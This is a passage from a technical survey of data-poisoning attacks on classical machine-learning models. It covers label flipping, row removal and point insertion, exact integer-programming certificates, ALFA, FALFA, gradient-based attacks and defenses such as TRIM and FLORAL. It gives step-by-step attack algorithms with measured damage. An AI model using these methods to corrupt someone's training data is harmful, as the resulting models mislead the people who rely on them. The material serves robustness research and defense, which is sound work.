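| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 10,800 | 0.01 | 1,390 | 98% |
| Loan | 18 | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 | 93% |
| Emo (BERT) | 768 | 11,678 | 560 | 2,153 | 97% |
| Tweet (BOW) | 300 | 18,000 | 7.7 | 4,256 | 100% |
| Census Income | 41 | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 | 33% |

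The upper bounds took less than two minutes per target to compute on average, and the lower bounds less than four. But the two are usually far apart. Only four of the 15 average lower bounds exceed 1, and on Census Income the upper bound is 29 times the lower bound. The lower bounds also vary widely between targets. On Census Income the median is 0, but for 5 percent of the targets the lower bound is above 500, which is a useful guarantee for those predictions.

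The high average lower bound for Emo (BERT) is unexpected, because its pieces have fewer points than features and should add nothing to the bound. Repeated points would explain it. If the target has the same features as some training points, the attacker must flip every one of those points that has a different label, however many features there are. The standard deviation of the lower bound is 1,086, about twice the mean, so a minority of targets with very high bounds probably accounts for most of the average.

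Gupta and colleagues also found that, on Census Income, flipping additional random labels beyond the upper bound sharply reduced the victim's accuracy without making the attack more likely to succeed. A defense that cleans the training labels by comparing each point with its nearest neighbors helped little. It raised the average bound they used to measure robustness, whether upper or lower, on only two of the 15 datasets.

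### Why a method that knows the learner can need fewer flips

Gupta and colleagues compared ROBUSTRANGE with IP-RELABEL, which Yang, Xu and Yu published in 2023. IP-RELABEL requires the victim's model and loss, which it uses to estimate each label's influence on the prediction. It sometimes fails to find any set of label flips, so the averages below cover only the targets for which it found one.

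| Dataset | ROBUSTRANGE flips | IP-RELABEL flips | Targets for which IP-RELABEL found flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10.8 | 227 | 8% |
| SST (BOW) | 1,758 | 67 | 100% |
| Loan | 3,548 | 42 | 60% |
| Essays (BOW) | 496 | 1,665 | 88% |
| Census Income | 2,542 | 7,013 | 19% |

When IP-RELABEL succeeded, it used fewer flips on average than ROBUSTRANGE on ten of the 15 datasets. Gupta and colleagues count each failure as if the attack had needed to flip the whole training set, and by that measure ROBUSTRANGE has the lower average on eight datasets.

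The gap on SST (BOW), a set of movie reviews, arises because the two methods solve different problems. ROBUSTRANGE's upper bounds have a mean of 1,758 and a standard deviation of only 24, so they hardly depend on the target. Nearly all of its flips change labels that a linear classifier would get wrong anyway. IP-RELABEL can leave those labels unchanged, because the victim learner doesn't need to fit them, and it only has to move the target's score past zero. If r is close to 1,758, the earlier inequality r ≤ k + e implies that a model that misclassifies the target after 67 flips must also get at least about 1,700 training labels wrong.

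The extra flips make ROBUSTRANGE's attack more reliable. After these flips, some linear classifier fits the training data perfectly while giving the target the wanted label. On SST (BOW), the retrained victim model gave the wanted label for 99 percent of targets with ROBUSTRANGE's flips and 61 percent with IP-RELABEL's, although IP-RELABEL had found a set of flips for every target. One likely reason is that flips chosen for one learner do not always work on another. ROBUSTRANGE had the higher success rate on every dataset except the two versions of Essays.

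### Removing rows from least squares

For row removal, Freund and Hopkins start from Moitra and Rohatgi's problem but require whole rows. If the first coefficient is positive and the attacker wants to eliminate it, their program is:

```
(1)  maximize    Σ a_i
(2)  subject to  Σ a_i x_ij (w·x_i − y_i) = 0    for every feature j
(3)              w_1 ≤ 0
(4)              a_i = 0 or 1                    for every row i
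```

Here a_i = 1 means row i stays, so line (1) maximizes the number of rows kept. Line (2) sets the gradient of the squared loss on the remaining rows to zero, which makes w a least-squares solution for them. Line (3) is the attacker's aim.

The program needs no big-M constant, but line (2) multiplies the unknown a_i by the unknown w, which a linear program cannot do. Gurobi replaces each product p = a_i w_j with a new variable and limits it with linear inequalities named after Garth McCormick. If w_j lies between −L and L, they are:

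```
−L a_i ≤ p ≤ L a_i
w_j − L(1 − a_i) ≤ p ≤ w_j + L(1 − a_i)
```

When a_i is 0, these constraints force p to be 0, and when a_i is 1, they force p to equal w_j. For values of a_i in between, p can differ from the true product. At a_i = ½ and w_j = 0, for example, the true product is 0, but p can be anything from −L/2 to L/2. The solver therefore also uses spatial branch and bound, which splits the range of w_j into smaller intervals. Halving the range halves the largest possible error. But dividing the range of each of d coefficients into ten intervals produces 10^d boxes, so adding features can greatly increase the solver's work.

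Freund and Hopkins report that on a laptop this approach handles 10 to 100 features with about 10,000 rows, or 100 to 1,000 features with about 1,000 rows. Their results support this claim for finding attacks but not for proving them optimal. On 100 synthetic rows with one feature and a constant, Gurobi proved in less than a second that the attacker must remove 63 rows. On 1,000 synthetic rows with four features, it found an attack that removes 409 rows but no lower bound above zero within its 60-second limit. It also found no useful lower bound for two published regressions with 48 and 211 features.

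Freund and Hopkins also wrote a spectral algorithm that avoided the failure with four features. It uses the largest singular values of matrices built from the data to bound how far removing any group of rows can move a coefficient. In under a second, it proved that the attacker must remove at least 102 of the 1,000 rows. On the real datasets, its bounds were weak or zero.

Gurobi often found better attacks when Freund and Hopkins let it remove fractions of rows. They then fully removed every row that the solver had partly removed, and refitted the regression to check the coefficient's sign. On the dataset with 48 features and 504 rows, this produced an attack that removed 28 rows within seconds. When the solver could remove only whole rows from the start, it took more than 30 minutes to find an attack, which removed 187 rows.

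A solver's proof of optimality also depends on the accuracy of its arithmetic. For the Mexican microcredit trial, removing one of 16,560 rows is enough, but Gurobi at first reported that the optimal solution was to remove every row. After Freund and Hopkins added a constraint that at least one row must stay, the solver found the correct answer.

### Encoding every step of training

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* does not assume that the victim reaches the minimum of its loss. It writes out every gradient step that the victim takes. For label flips against a linear SVM, with labels of ±1 and slightly simplified notation, the program is:

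```
(1)  maximize    the number of test points that the final model gets wrong
(2)  subject to  Σ s_i ≤ k,   where s_i = 1 if ỹ_i ≠ y_i
     and at every training step t, for the points i in batch B:
(3)              h_i = 1 if ỹ_i(w_(t−1)·x_i + b_(t−1)) < 1, otherwise h_i = 0
(4)              w_t = w_(t−1) + (α/|B|) Σ h_i ỹ_i x_i,   and similarly for b_t
```

Line (2) allows at most k flips, with ỹ_i as the poisoned label. Line (3) records whether the hinge loss of each point in the batch is above zero, because only those points affect the weights. Line (4) is the gradient step with learning rate α. Big-M constraints turn the "if" in line (3) into linear inequalities, and they do the same for the test predictions in line (1). (The printed version contains two slips. Its gradient formula gives no update for one of the two classes, and its formula for test error counts correct predictions.)

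The program assumes fixed starting weights and a fixed order of the training data, so its answer is exact for one training run. A run with a different random seed could need a different number of flips.

It is also large. The Iris experiment described below makes four passes over 80 training points, so line (3) alone needs 320 yes-or-no variables. The attacker's choice of data determines all their values, but the solver treats them as separate unknowns.

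The experiments used Gurobi with eight threads and a limit of one hour per problem:

| Dataset | Training points | Test points | Features | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 80 | 20 | 4 | replace 8 points with arbitrary ones |
| Diabetes | 320 | 89 | 10 | shift 50 labels by up to 0.5 |
| Halfmoons | 100 | 40 | 9, computed from 2 | flip labels |

On Halfmoons, the solver proved its attack optimal only for budgets below six flips. There are C(100, 5) = 75,287,520 ways to flip exactly five of 100 labels. If one retraining takes a millisecond, eight processor cores can try them all in under three hours. Six flips would take about 16 times as long. On this dataset, the solver stopped proving optimality at about the budget at which brute force becomes impractical.

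The Diabetes attack shows a much larger advantage. The solver found the optimal way to keep the training loss high throughout training, which made the loss oscillate instead of settling. There are about 10⁵⁹ ways to choose 50 labels out of 320. Using linear regression as the learner probably helped the solver. With squared loss and fixed features, every weight at every step is a linear function of the labels, so the program doesn't need the yes-or-no variables of line (3).

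The solver still produced valid certificates for six or more flips on Halfmoons. Earlier methods that relax each training step separately could not guarantee accuracy above zero in any of these experiments.

### Why tighter constraints helped the bound more than the attack

A big-M constraint needs a lower and an upper limit on the quantity it controls, here the model's score. Uncertainty about the weights grows with each training step, so these limits can be very far apart by the end of training. Suppose a test point has true label +1 and a score of 1, so the model classifies it correctly. The variable p for its prediction is 1 for a positive score and 0 for a negative one, and the program requires the score to be at most U × p, where U is the upper limit. If U is 100, p can be as low as 0.01 in the relaxation, so the point can count as 0.99 of an error. If U is 2, p must be at least 0.5,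 so the point can count as at most half an error.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* tightened these limits in two ways on Iris. First, it solved two smaller problems to find the lowest and highest scores the trained model could give to any test point. Second, it used separate variables for the clean points and the attacker's replacements, so that the wide limits needed for arbitrary data did not apply to the clean points. Both changes brought the proven bound down faster but had little effect on the best attack found.

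Tightening the relaxation did not improve the attack, because it removes only impossible combinations. A real attack does as much damage as before, and the solver still has to find it. The improvement came from a local search that swaps a few poisoned points for clean ones, retrains many candidates at once on a graphics processor, and passes any better attack to the solver. This also shortened the proof of optimality considerably, because a better incumbent solution lets the solver discard more subproblems. For budgets of up to about four label flips, the local search can try every possibility and prove optimality by itself.

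### Encoding the trained SVM directly

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) replaces the training steps with the conditions that a fully trained SVM must satisfy. An SVM without a bias term gives each training point x_i a number α_i between 0 and C, and its score at the target x_t is Σ α_i y_i Q(x_i, x_t). Q is the dot product for a linear SVM and the neural tangent kernel for an infinitely wide neural network.

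If s_i is the model's score at training point i, training is complete when every point is in one of three states:

- α_i = 0 and y_i s_i ≥ 1
- α_i = C and y_i s_i ≤ 1
- α_i is between 0 and C, and y_i s_i = 1

The program uses three binary variables per point, two to choose the state and one for the label, so m labels require 3m in total. It also contains products of labels and α values, which linear inequalities can represent exactly because each label has only two possible values. Valid big-M constants can be computed from the data, although they are often hard to find for conditions of this kind, because no score can exceed C times the sum of |Q(x_i, x_j)| over the training points j.

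Sabanayagam and colleagues applied the method to graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. On a two-class citation dataset, with an attacker who can flip 20 percent of the labels, they could not certify any prediction when they considered each one separately. But the attacker has to choose one set of flips for all predictions. With 50 test nodes, no such set could change 60 percent or more of the predictions of the main neural networks they compared.

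Most of their datasets had only ten labeled nodes per class. They describe brute force as infeasible beyond one or two flips, but 20 labels in two classes have only about a million possible labelings, and a computer could train an SVM on each. The integer program becomes more useful with more labels, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues put its practical limit at a few hundred training points.

### Inserting points with chosen features

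An attacker who inserts points also has to choose continuous features, which makes exact solutions even harder. Moreira Costa and colleagues describe two recent bilevel programs for regression. Şuvak and colleagues (2026) choose the features of the inserted points to maximize a linear regression's squared error on the clean training data, and their attacks did more damage than those of an earlier algorithm. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues (2025) attack ridge regression with some categorical features, which they represent with binary variables. They replaced the inner problem with its optimality conditions, but this introduces variables with no natural bounds, which solvers handle poorly. Even after deriving bounds, they could solve only toy examples to proven optimality and used a heuristic for the rest.

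For logistic regression with penalty λ‖w‖², Moreira Costa and colleagues derive such limits from the training objective. All-zero weights give a loss of N ln 2 on N points, and the trained weights must do at least as well, so they cannot be too large. The exact bound is ‖w‖ < √(N ln 2 / 2λ), or 5.9 for 100 points and λ = 1. Solving small convex problems in advance narrowed the weights' ranges to between 18 and 67 percent of their original width. The ranges for the inserted points hardly changed, because the attacker can place them anywhere in the allowed box.

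They also rewrote the program so that products of two unknowns are the only nonconvex part. On eight datasets with a one-hour limit, SCIP proved much stronger bounds with the new version, but certifying an attack as optimal remained difficult. A local solver, which does not prove optimality, computed an attack in less than a second on average on seven of the eight datasets.

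## Attacks that relax the discrete choice to a continuous problem

Exact solvers use relaxations to prove bounds, but an attacker who only wants a good attack can use a relaxation to find one. The attacker lets each 0-or-1 choice take any value from 0 to 1, improves the attack by continuous optimization, and rounds the result. ALFA, the attack on SVMs that Xiao and colleagues published in 2012, works this way, and researchers still test defenses against it and its variants.

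### ALFA step by step

The bilevel problem asks for the flips that maximize the trained classifier's loss on test data. ALFA finds an approximate answer in five steps:

1. Duplicate every training point and give the copy the opposite label. A variable q_i is 1 if the attacker uses the flipped copy of point i and 0 if they use the original.
2. Replace the attacker's goal with a difference of losses on the poisoned data: the new classifier's loss minus the clean classifier's loss.
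3. Let each q_i take any value from 0 to 1.
4. Alternate between two easy problems until nothing changes. With q fixed, finding the classifier is a quadratic program, which amounts to training an SVM on weighted points. With the classifier fixed, finding q is a linear program.
5. Flip the labels with the largest q_i until the budget runs out.

After the first two steps, the problem reads:

```
minimize over q and f    γ Σ [(1 − q_i) D_i(y_i) + q_i D_i(−y_i)] + ‖f‖²
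where                    D_i(y) = V(y, f(x_i)) − V(y, f_S(x_i))
subject to               Σ c_i q_i ≤ C   and   q_i = 0 or 1 for every i
```

Here f_S is the classifier trained on the clean data. The attacker looks for labels that f_S gets badly wrong but a new classifier can fit well. The learner also wants a classifier that fits the poisoned labels, so the attacker and the learner minimize over f together, and the problem is no longer nested.

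The relaxation in step 3 of ALFA usually loses no optimality. For a fixed classifier, each label contributes a separate term to the sum. If all flips use the same amount of the budget and the budget is a whole number of flips, the best q flips the labels that lower the sum most, up to the budget. The linear program can then be solved by sorting, and its solution already consists of 0s and 1s. If some flips use more of the budget than others, the solution needs at most one fractional value.

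ALFA gives up optimality in step 2 because the new goal does not include the test data. It does so again in step 4 because the alternation can stop at a solution that changing q or f alone does not improve, but changing both together would.

The five-point example shows both problems if squared loss replaces the hinge loss. Without a penalty, the goal in step 2 is then to move the slope as far as possible from its clean value of 5/19, in either direction. Flipping the label at x = 2 lowers the slope to 1/19, and flipping the one at x = −2 raises it to 9/19, so these two flips score equally under this goal. But if the label at x = −2 was already wrong, flipping it improves the model.

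The result of the alternation depends on where it starts. With a budget of one flip and a current slope above 5/19, the sorting step flips x = −2, retraining gives a slope of 9/19, and the procedure stops. From a slope below 5/19, it flips x = 3 and reaches −1/19, the best result for one flip. ALFA's starting rule chooses x = 3. In its first round, it flips the labels that the clean classifier fits most confidently, those of correctly classified points far from the boundary. Later rounds correct this choice using the retrained classifier.

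### What ALFA achieved in 2012

Xiao and colleagues first tested ALFA on two-dimensional synthetic data, flipping 20 of the 100 training labels. They compared it with flipping labels at random, flipping those nearest the boundary, and flipping those furthest from it. They attacked a linear SVM and an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which can learn a curved boundary. The table gives test error in percent.

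| Data and victim | No flips | Random | Nearest | Furthest | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pattern, linear SVM | 1.8 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 21.8 |
| Linear pattern, RBF SVM | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 26.5 | 32.4 |
| Parabolic pattern, linear SVM | 23.5 | 28.8 | 29.2 | 40.5 | 48.0 |
| Parabolic pattern, RBF SVM | 5.1 | 9.4 | 10.1 | 12.9 | 40.8 |

At the time, most research on label noise assumed that errors were random. These results showed that robustness to random errors is little evidence of robustness to errors chosen by an attacker. ALFA usually converged within 5 to 10 rounds, so it took seconds, while the exhaustive search had not finished after a month.

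On ten real datasets with 200 training points each, ALFA again needed fewer flips than the simpler strategies to raise the error to 50 percent, the level of random guessing. Against the RBF kernel, 20 flips were enough on many datasets. When many flips were allowed, flipping the labels of the furthest points sometimes pushed the error above 50 percent, so a defender could make the classifier useful again by reversing its predictions. ALFA kept the error near 50 percent. For linear SVMs, the number of flips needed to reach 50 percent grew roughly in proportion to the size of the training set.

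### Soft labels, tilted boundaries and clusters of flips

*Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022; first published in a journal in 2015) compares ALFA with three new or revised attacks.

The alfa-cr attack relaxes the labels themselves. Each label can take any real value in a fixed range, and the attacker follows the gradient of the SVM's loss on the original labels, updating the SVM after every step. At regular intervals, the algorithm turns the labels that have moved furthest into real flips, allowing one more flip each time until it uses up the budget. A label that moves from +1 to −1 passes through 0, where the hinge loss is 1 whatever the score, so the point has no influence on training, as if it had been removed.

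Alfa-tilt maximizes the angle between the clean boundary and the poisoned one, instead of a loss. It draws a random hyperplane, flips labels that should turn the boundary toward it, retrains, and measures the rotation. After many draws, it keeps the set of flips that rotated the boundary most. (The printed formula maximizes the cosine of the angle, which would select the smallest rotation, but the surrounding text makes clear that the largest is intended.) The algorithm tends to flip points that the clean SVM classifies reliably rather than the support vectors, which determine the boundary.

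The correlated-clusters attack searches directly over sets of label flips instead of relaxing the problem. It starts with random single flips and tries adding random flips to each set. It retrains the SVM after each addition to count the errors the addition causes, and keeps a small number of the most damaging sets.

With 20 percent of the labels flipped, all four attacks brought the error close to 50 percent on most of five real datasets, while the random, nearest and furthest strategies hardly reached 30 percent. Correlated clusters was the strongest attack overall but took much longer to run, and ALFA and alfa-tilt did about as well on two of the datasets. On two others, DNA and seismic data, correlated clusters did more damage than ALFA with the same budget, so ALFA's flips were not optimal there. None of these comparisons included the true optimum.

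In 2017 Mengchen Zhao and colleagues applied projected gradient ascent to label attacks. This method steps along the gradient of the attacker's goal, then moves to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints. They allowed arbitrary goals and also studied whether label flips computed against one model harm another that the attacker cannot inspect.

### FALFA's linear program

Chang, Dobbie and Wicker (2023), in *Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data*, adapted ALFA to models trained with logistic loss, including neural networks. Their attack, FALFA, minimizes the same difference of losses, but logistic loss makes the linear program simpler. With labels 0 and 1, the loss at score s is

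```
ln(1 + e^s) − y s,
```

which is linear in the label y. For a fixed poisoned model with scores s′_i, choosing the new labels y′_i therefore means maximizing

```
Σ y′_i (s′_i − s_i),
```

where s_i is the clean model's score. FALFA starts with random flips, retrains, solves this linear program for new labels, and repeats until the labels stop changing.

Chang and colleagues note that the simplex method returns 0s and 1s even if the program allows values in between, because it always finds a corner of the feasible region. This is guaranteed only when the budget is a whole number. A budget of 10% of the 1,097 training labels in their Banknote dataset is 109.7, which can leave one label fractional.

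As with ALFA, sorting can replace the linear program. The attacker sorts the points by how far their scores moved away from their labels after the last retraining (down for 1s, up for 0s) and flips the labels of those that moved furthest.

On ten tabular datasets with 10 percent of the labels flipped, FALFA lowered test accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, ALFA by 7.4, and random flips by 1.0. The results varied widely by dataset. FALFA lowered accuracy more than ALFA on the Phoneme data (11.6 points versus 6.8) but less on the Yeast data (2.3 versus 10.4). Chang and colleagues computed FALFA's flips with a neural network and ALFA's with an RBF SVM, so these differences may come partly from the models.

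FALFA's clearest gain over ALFA was speed. On the dataset with the largest difference, FALFA took 22 seconds and ALFA took 406, although ALFA's time varied greatly between runs. On another dataset, FALFA took 5.3 seconds and ALFA took 7.4. Chang and colleagues attribute the gain to a linear program with half as many variables and to faster convergence, typically in two rounds instead of more than five. Either attack could replace the linear program with sorting, which would take almost no time and leave retraining as the slowest step.

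Both attacks also tend to be hard to notice, because their objective favors labels that a classifier can fit. On the Yeast data, the model's accuracy on the poisoned training set rose as the attacker flipped more labels, so a victim who checked only that accuracy would have thought the task was getting easier.

### A benchmark for newer defenses

Recent papers use these attacks mainly to test defenses. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, propose FLORAL, which trains an SVM against a simulated attacker. In each round, the attacker finds the points that most influence the boundary, which are those with the largest dual variables (the α_i in the SVM's optimality conditions), and flips the labels of a random subset of them. The SVM then takes one training step on the new labels.

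This simulated attacker targets the support vectors that alfa-tilt tends to leave alone. Bal and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on images of handwritten 1s and 7s. The table gives final test accuracy in percent for an ordinary SVM and for FLORAL, both with an RBF kernel.

| Labels flipped | SVM, support vectors attacked | FLORAL, support vectors attacked | SVM, alfa-tilt | FLORAL, alfa-tilt |
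|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97.4 | 98.4 | 98.0 | 99.0 |
| 10% | 92.0 | 97.8 | 97.0 | 98.2 |
| 25% | 74.1 | 83.0 | 71.3 | 78.8 |

Flipping support vectors did more damage to the ordinary SVM than alfa-tilt when 10 percent of labels were flipped, but less at 25 percent, so neither attack is always better. FLORAL improved accuracy in every case. But neither attack is known to be optimal, so FLORAL's accuracy could fall well below 78.8 percent under the most damaging choice of 25 percent of labels. Bal and colleagues acknowledge that FLORAL's effectiveness may vary under other attacks.

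### Following the gradient through training

An attacker who inserts points can choose continuous feature values, so there is no discrete choice to relax. They can move an inserted point in small steps, each in a direction that does more damage. To find that direction, they calculate how the trained model changes as the point moves, which doesn't require retraining for every possible direction.

Let x_c be the features of the inserted point, w the trained weights, and A(w) the attacker's goal, such as the loss on a validation set. Training is complete when the gradient G(w, x_c) of the training objective is zero. If x_c changes slightly, w must change so that G stays at zero:

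```
(∂G/∂w)(dw/dx_c) + ∂G/∂x_c = 0

so   dw/dx_c = −(∂G/∂w)⁻¹ (∂G/∂x_c)

and  dA/dx_c = (∇A)ᵀ (dw/dx_c).
```

In the first line, the direct effect of moving the point and the effect of the weights' response must cancel. The second line gives that response, and the third uses the chain rule to get the effect of moving the point on the attacker's goal.

In *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, Mei and Zhu (2015) computed attacks on a broad family of convex learners using the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which extend "gradient = 0" to problems with constraints. Their method requires continuous changes to the training data, so they left label flips in classification to future work.

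Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had already derived such a gradient for SVMs in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012). Moving the attack point slightly changes the influence of only the points exactly on the margin (those with α_i between 0 and C), so the attacker can compute how the model changes by solving a small system of linear equations.

The formula holds only while no point moves onto or off the margin. Biggio and colleagues therefore take small steps of fixed length and update the SVM after each one. If the attack point moves beyond the margin, it no longer affects the SVM, so the gradient becomes zero and the attack stalls. To avoid this, they start from an existing point with its label flipped, which the SVM is likely to misclassify.

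### Why the ascent can end in the wrong place

The method finds only local optima, even though it computes this gradient using a fully trained model each time. This is because the attacker's objective is neither convex nor concave in the position of the inserted point, although the training problem is convex in the weights.

In the five-point example, inserting one point at x_c with label −1 gives the slope

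```
w(x_c) = (5 − x_c) / (19 + x_c²).
```

The attacker wants a negative slope and may place the point anywhere from −20 to 20. The result of small downhill steps depends on the starting position:

| Start | Slope at the start | Direction of movement | End | Final slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_c = 3 | 0.071 | right | 11.6 | −0.043 |
| x_c = −2 | 0.304 | left | −20 | 0.060 |

From x_c = 3, the attack finds the best position and succeeds. From x_c = −2, each step to the left lowers the slope, but no number of steps makes it negative. To reach the successful region, the attacker would first have to move the point right, which temporarily raises the slope. Restarting from several positions solves the problem here, but an image with hundreds of pixels has far too many starting positions to try them all.

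Biggio and colleagues checked their method on a two-dimensional dataset by calculating the error for every position on a grid. The ascent reached a good local maximum with both a linear and an RBF kernel. They then attacked linear SVMs, each trained on 100 images to distinguish two handwritten digits. In the runs they illustrate, one inserted image raised the test error from 2–5 percent to 15–20 percent. The attack gradually reshaped the image to look like the class whose label it carried. For example, a 7 labeled 1 became straighter at the bottom.

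With 784 pixels and only 100 training images, a single point probably has unusually strong influence. In Chang and colleagues' experiments on small tabular datasets, the same insertion attack lowered accuracy by 3.4 points on average when the attacker added 10 percent more data, less than half the damage of ALFA's flips. On one dataset, insertion did more damage than both flipping attacks, but it took more than two hours. An attacker inserting several points this way usually optimizes them one at a time, which can miss combinations that work well together.

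### Choosing the response as well as the features

In classification attacks of this kind, the attacker fixes the label of each inserted point before optimizing its features, whereas in regression the attacker can optimize the response too. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues adapted an existing gradient attack to regression this way in *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018). They scaled all features and responses to lie between 0 and 1 and attacked four linear models, including least squares and ridge regression. Their framework also lets the attacker choose how to initialize the points and which loss to maximize.

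For least squares and ridge regression, the trained weights are a linear function of the inserted response, so the squared error on validation data is a convex function of that response. For any given features, the most damaging response is therefore at one end of the allowed range, and the attacker can find it by trying 0 and 1. Choosing the features is still a nonconvex problem.

In one comparison, these attacks produced a mean squared error 6.83 times that of the earlier gradient attack and 155.7 times that of the clean model. In a case study on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the attack changed the recommended dose for three quarters of the patients by 93 percent on average. Jagielski and colleagues also designed a faster attack that uses only statistical properties of the data and limited access to the model, but it generally did less damage than the gradient attack. Their defense,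 TRIM, repeatedly fits the regression while leaving out the points with the largest errors. With TRIM, the median increase in mean squared error over all attacks, models and datasets was 6.1 percent.

How the attacker measures effort can greatly change the attack. Mei and Zhu studied a regression of the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. The slope was about −0.1 days per year, a sign of warming, and the attacker wanted to eliminate the trend by altering the responses.

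If effort is the sum of the squared changes, the best attack spreads the changes over the whole century, adding 0.1 × (year − 1950) days to each year's value, so no value changes by more than 5 days. If effort is the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack changes only the first or last year's value, by about 172 days, which anyone who looked at the data would notice. Both attacks have exact formulas and need no gradient steps, because the least-squares slope is linear in the responses.

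### Choosing the poisoned model first

Inserting points is hard in large part because the attacker does not know in advance which model the victim will learn. The attacker can avoid this by first choosing a harmful target model w† and then looking for training data that produce it.

Mei and Zhu used such targets with their gradient method. In an experiment on wine ratings, the attacker's goal was to make alcohol the only important feature in an SVM. They made the target by training on labels that depended only on alcohol, then changed the features of the real training data until the SVM learned similar weights. They measured effort using the squared changes to the features. This attack took an effort of 370, compared with 515 for a simpler attack that moved each point just far enough for the target model to fit it. In a second experiment, they made a spam filter ignore the word "credit" with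 an effort of 232. Setting that feature to zero in every message would have required 390.

When the attacker inserts points instead, fixing the target can make the problem convex. As with label flips, the gradient at w† has to be zero:

```
g(w†) + Σ ∇V(w†; x_j, y_j) = 0,   summed over the inserted points j.
```

Here g is again the clean gradient, and ∇V is the gradient of an inserted point's loss, including any constant multiplier. With hinge loss, a point that violates its margin contributes a fixed multiple of −y_j x_j. Because w† is known, both this contribution and the margin condition are linear in the unknown features. If the allowed features form a convex set and the attacker has chosen how many points to insert with each label, a standard solver can find the features that bring the total gradient closest to zero. This is the KKT attack in Koh, Steinhardt and Liang's *Stronger Data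 Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*.

The corresponding equation for label flips is hard to solve because the attacker can only include or leave out fixed vectors. Inserted points can vary continuously, so the attacker can adjust them until the sum satisfies the equation. Choosing the target is still hard, because a very harmful target may require too many points, while one that is easy to reach may do little damage.

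The min-max attack, which Steinhardt, Koh and Liang introduced in 2017, needs no target but changes the goal. Instead of maximizing the trained model's loss on clean data alone, it maximizes the loss on the clean and inserted data together:

```
maximize over the inserted points   min over w   (clean loss + loss on the inserted points).
```

If the attacker may insert fractional amounts of each possible point, this is a concave maximization problem, so every local maximum is a global one. The algorithm repeatedly finds the allowed point with the highest loss under the current model, adds it, and updates the model. Because losses are never negative, the optimal value is an upper bound on the trained model's clean loss. The bound can be loose, since inserted points that the model does not fit raise the combined loss without necessarily harming its other predictions. ALFA's substitute goal,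 by contrast, rewards poisoned labels that the new model fits well.

The model-targeted attack that Suya and colleagues published in 2021 adds poisoning points one at a time to move the trained model toward a chosen target model. It repeatedly trains a model on the current data, finds the allowed point whose loss under that model most exceeds its loss under the target, and adds that point to the data. For suitable convex losses, the trained model approaches the target as the number of added points grows.

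The same comparison gives a lower bound on the number of points needed to reach a target. Suppose the attacker in the five-point example wants a slope of −0.01 and may insert points with labels ±1 and features between −3 and 3. On the clean data, the total squared loss is 0.1019 higher at this slope than at a slope of 0. One inserted point can make up at most 0.0591 of this difference, so one point is not enough. Two points with label −1 at about x = 2.67 produce the target slope, so the minimum is 2. This result applies only to this target, and another harmful model might need fewer points.

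### Is bilevel optimization necessary at all?

Cinà, Vascon and colleagues, in *The Hammer and the Nut*, tested whether an attack on a linear classifier needs to account for the victim's training. Their attack, BetaPoisoning, places points where one class is densest and gives them the other class's label. It estimates the density from a separate data sample, without training a model or using the victim's training set.

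BetaPoisoning reduces the number of unknowns by building each poisoned image as a weighted sum of a few real images from the class and optimizing only the weights. For images with 3,072 features, the attacker chooses a few weights per poisoned image instead of 3,072 feature values.

A simple calculation for logistic regression helps explain why this can work. When the weights are zero, a training point and a copy with the opposite label have opposite gradients, which cancel. A hundred wrongly labeled points in the middle of a class of 200 can therefore cancel roughly half of that class's contribution to the initial gradient.

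Cinà and colleagues compared BetaPoisoning with gradient attacks on the bilevel problem, using SVMs and logistic regression. The first experiment used pairs of handwritten digits, with 400 training images and up to 100 poisoned ones. The second used pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with 300 training images. BetaPoisoning reduced accuracy about as much as the gradient attacks, and sometimes more when the victim had a weak penalty on large weights.

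BetaPoisoning was also much faster at producing the 100 poisoned digits. The gradient attacks retrain the victim's model many times for each poisoned point, whereas BetaPoisoning only recalculates a density. For logistic regression, its speed advantage was even larger on CIFAR-10, where the images have about four times as many features.

This is good evidence that an attacker who can insert many points does not need to solve the bilevel problem when the victim is linear. BetaPoisoning may still be far from optimal, because the gradient attacks it matched are only locally optimal. Cinà and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which the most damaging position under the bilevel objective is far from the dense region that BetaPoisoning chooses. The benefit of placing each point well may also be hard to see at a poisoning rate of 20 percent, and it matters more to an attacker who can insert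 only a few points.

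## Attacks that pick training points greedily or by lattice reduction

An attacker who cannot insert points has to work with the training examples that already exist. The simplest alternative to searching over sets of them is to pick one at a time. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, attack linear classifiers as follows:

1. Flip one label, retrain the classifier, record its loss on a validation set, and restore the label.
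2. Do the same for every other label that still has its original value.
3. Permanently flip the label that produced the highest loss.
4. Repeat from step 1 until the budget runs out.

With m training points, the first round takes m retrainings, the second takes m − 1, and so on, so p flips take pm − p(p − 1)/2 retrainings. Choosing 20 flips among 100 labels takes 1,810 retrainings, whereas an exhaustive search would have to try about 5 × 10²⁰ sets. For the 20 flips among 300 labels that Xiao and colleagues failed to find in a month, the greedy search would take 5,810 retrainings.

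Paudice and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the training data, the features and the loss. They trained a linear classifier with hinge loss on sets of 100 points. On average over ten random splits, flipping 20 labels multiplied the test error by 2.8 on breast cancer data, by 4.5 on spam and by 6.0 on handwritten 1s and 7s. Larger datasets require much more retraining. Flipping 1 percent of 10,000 labels would take almost a million training runs.

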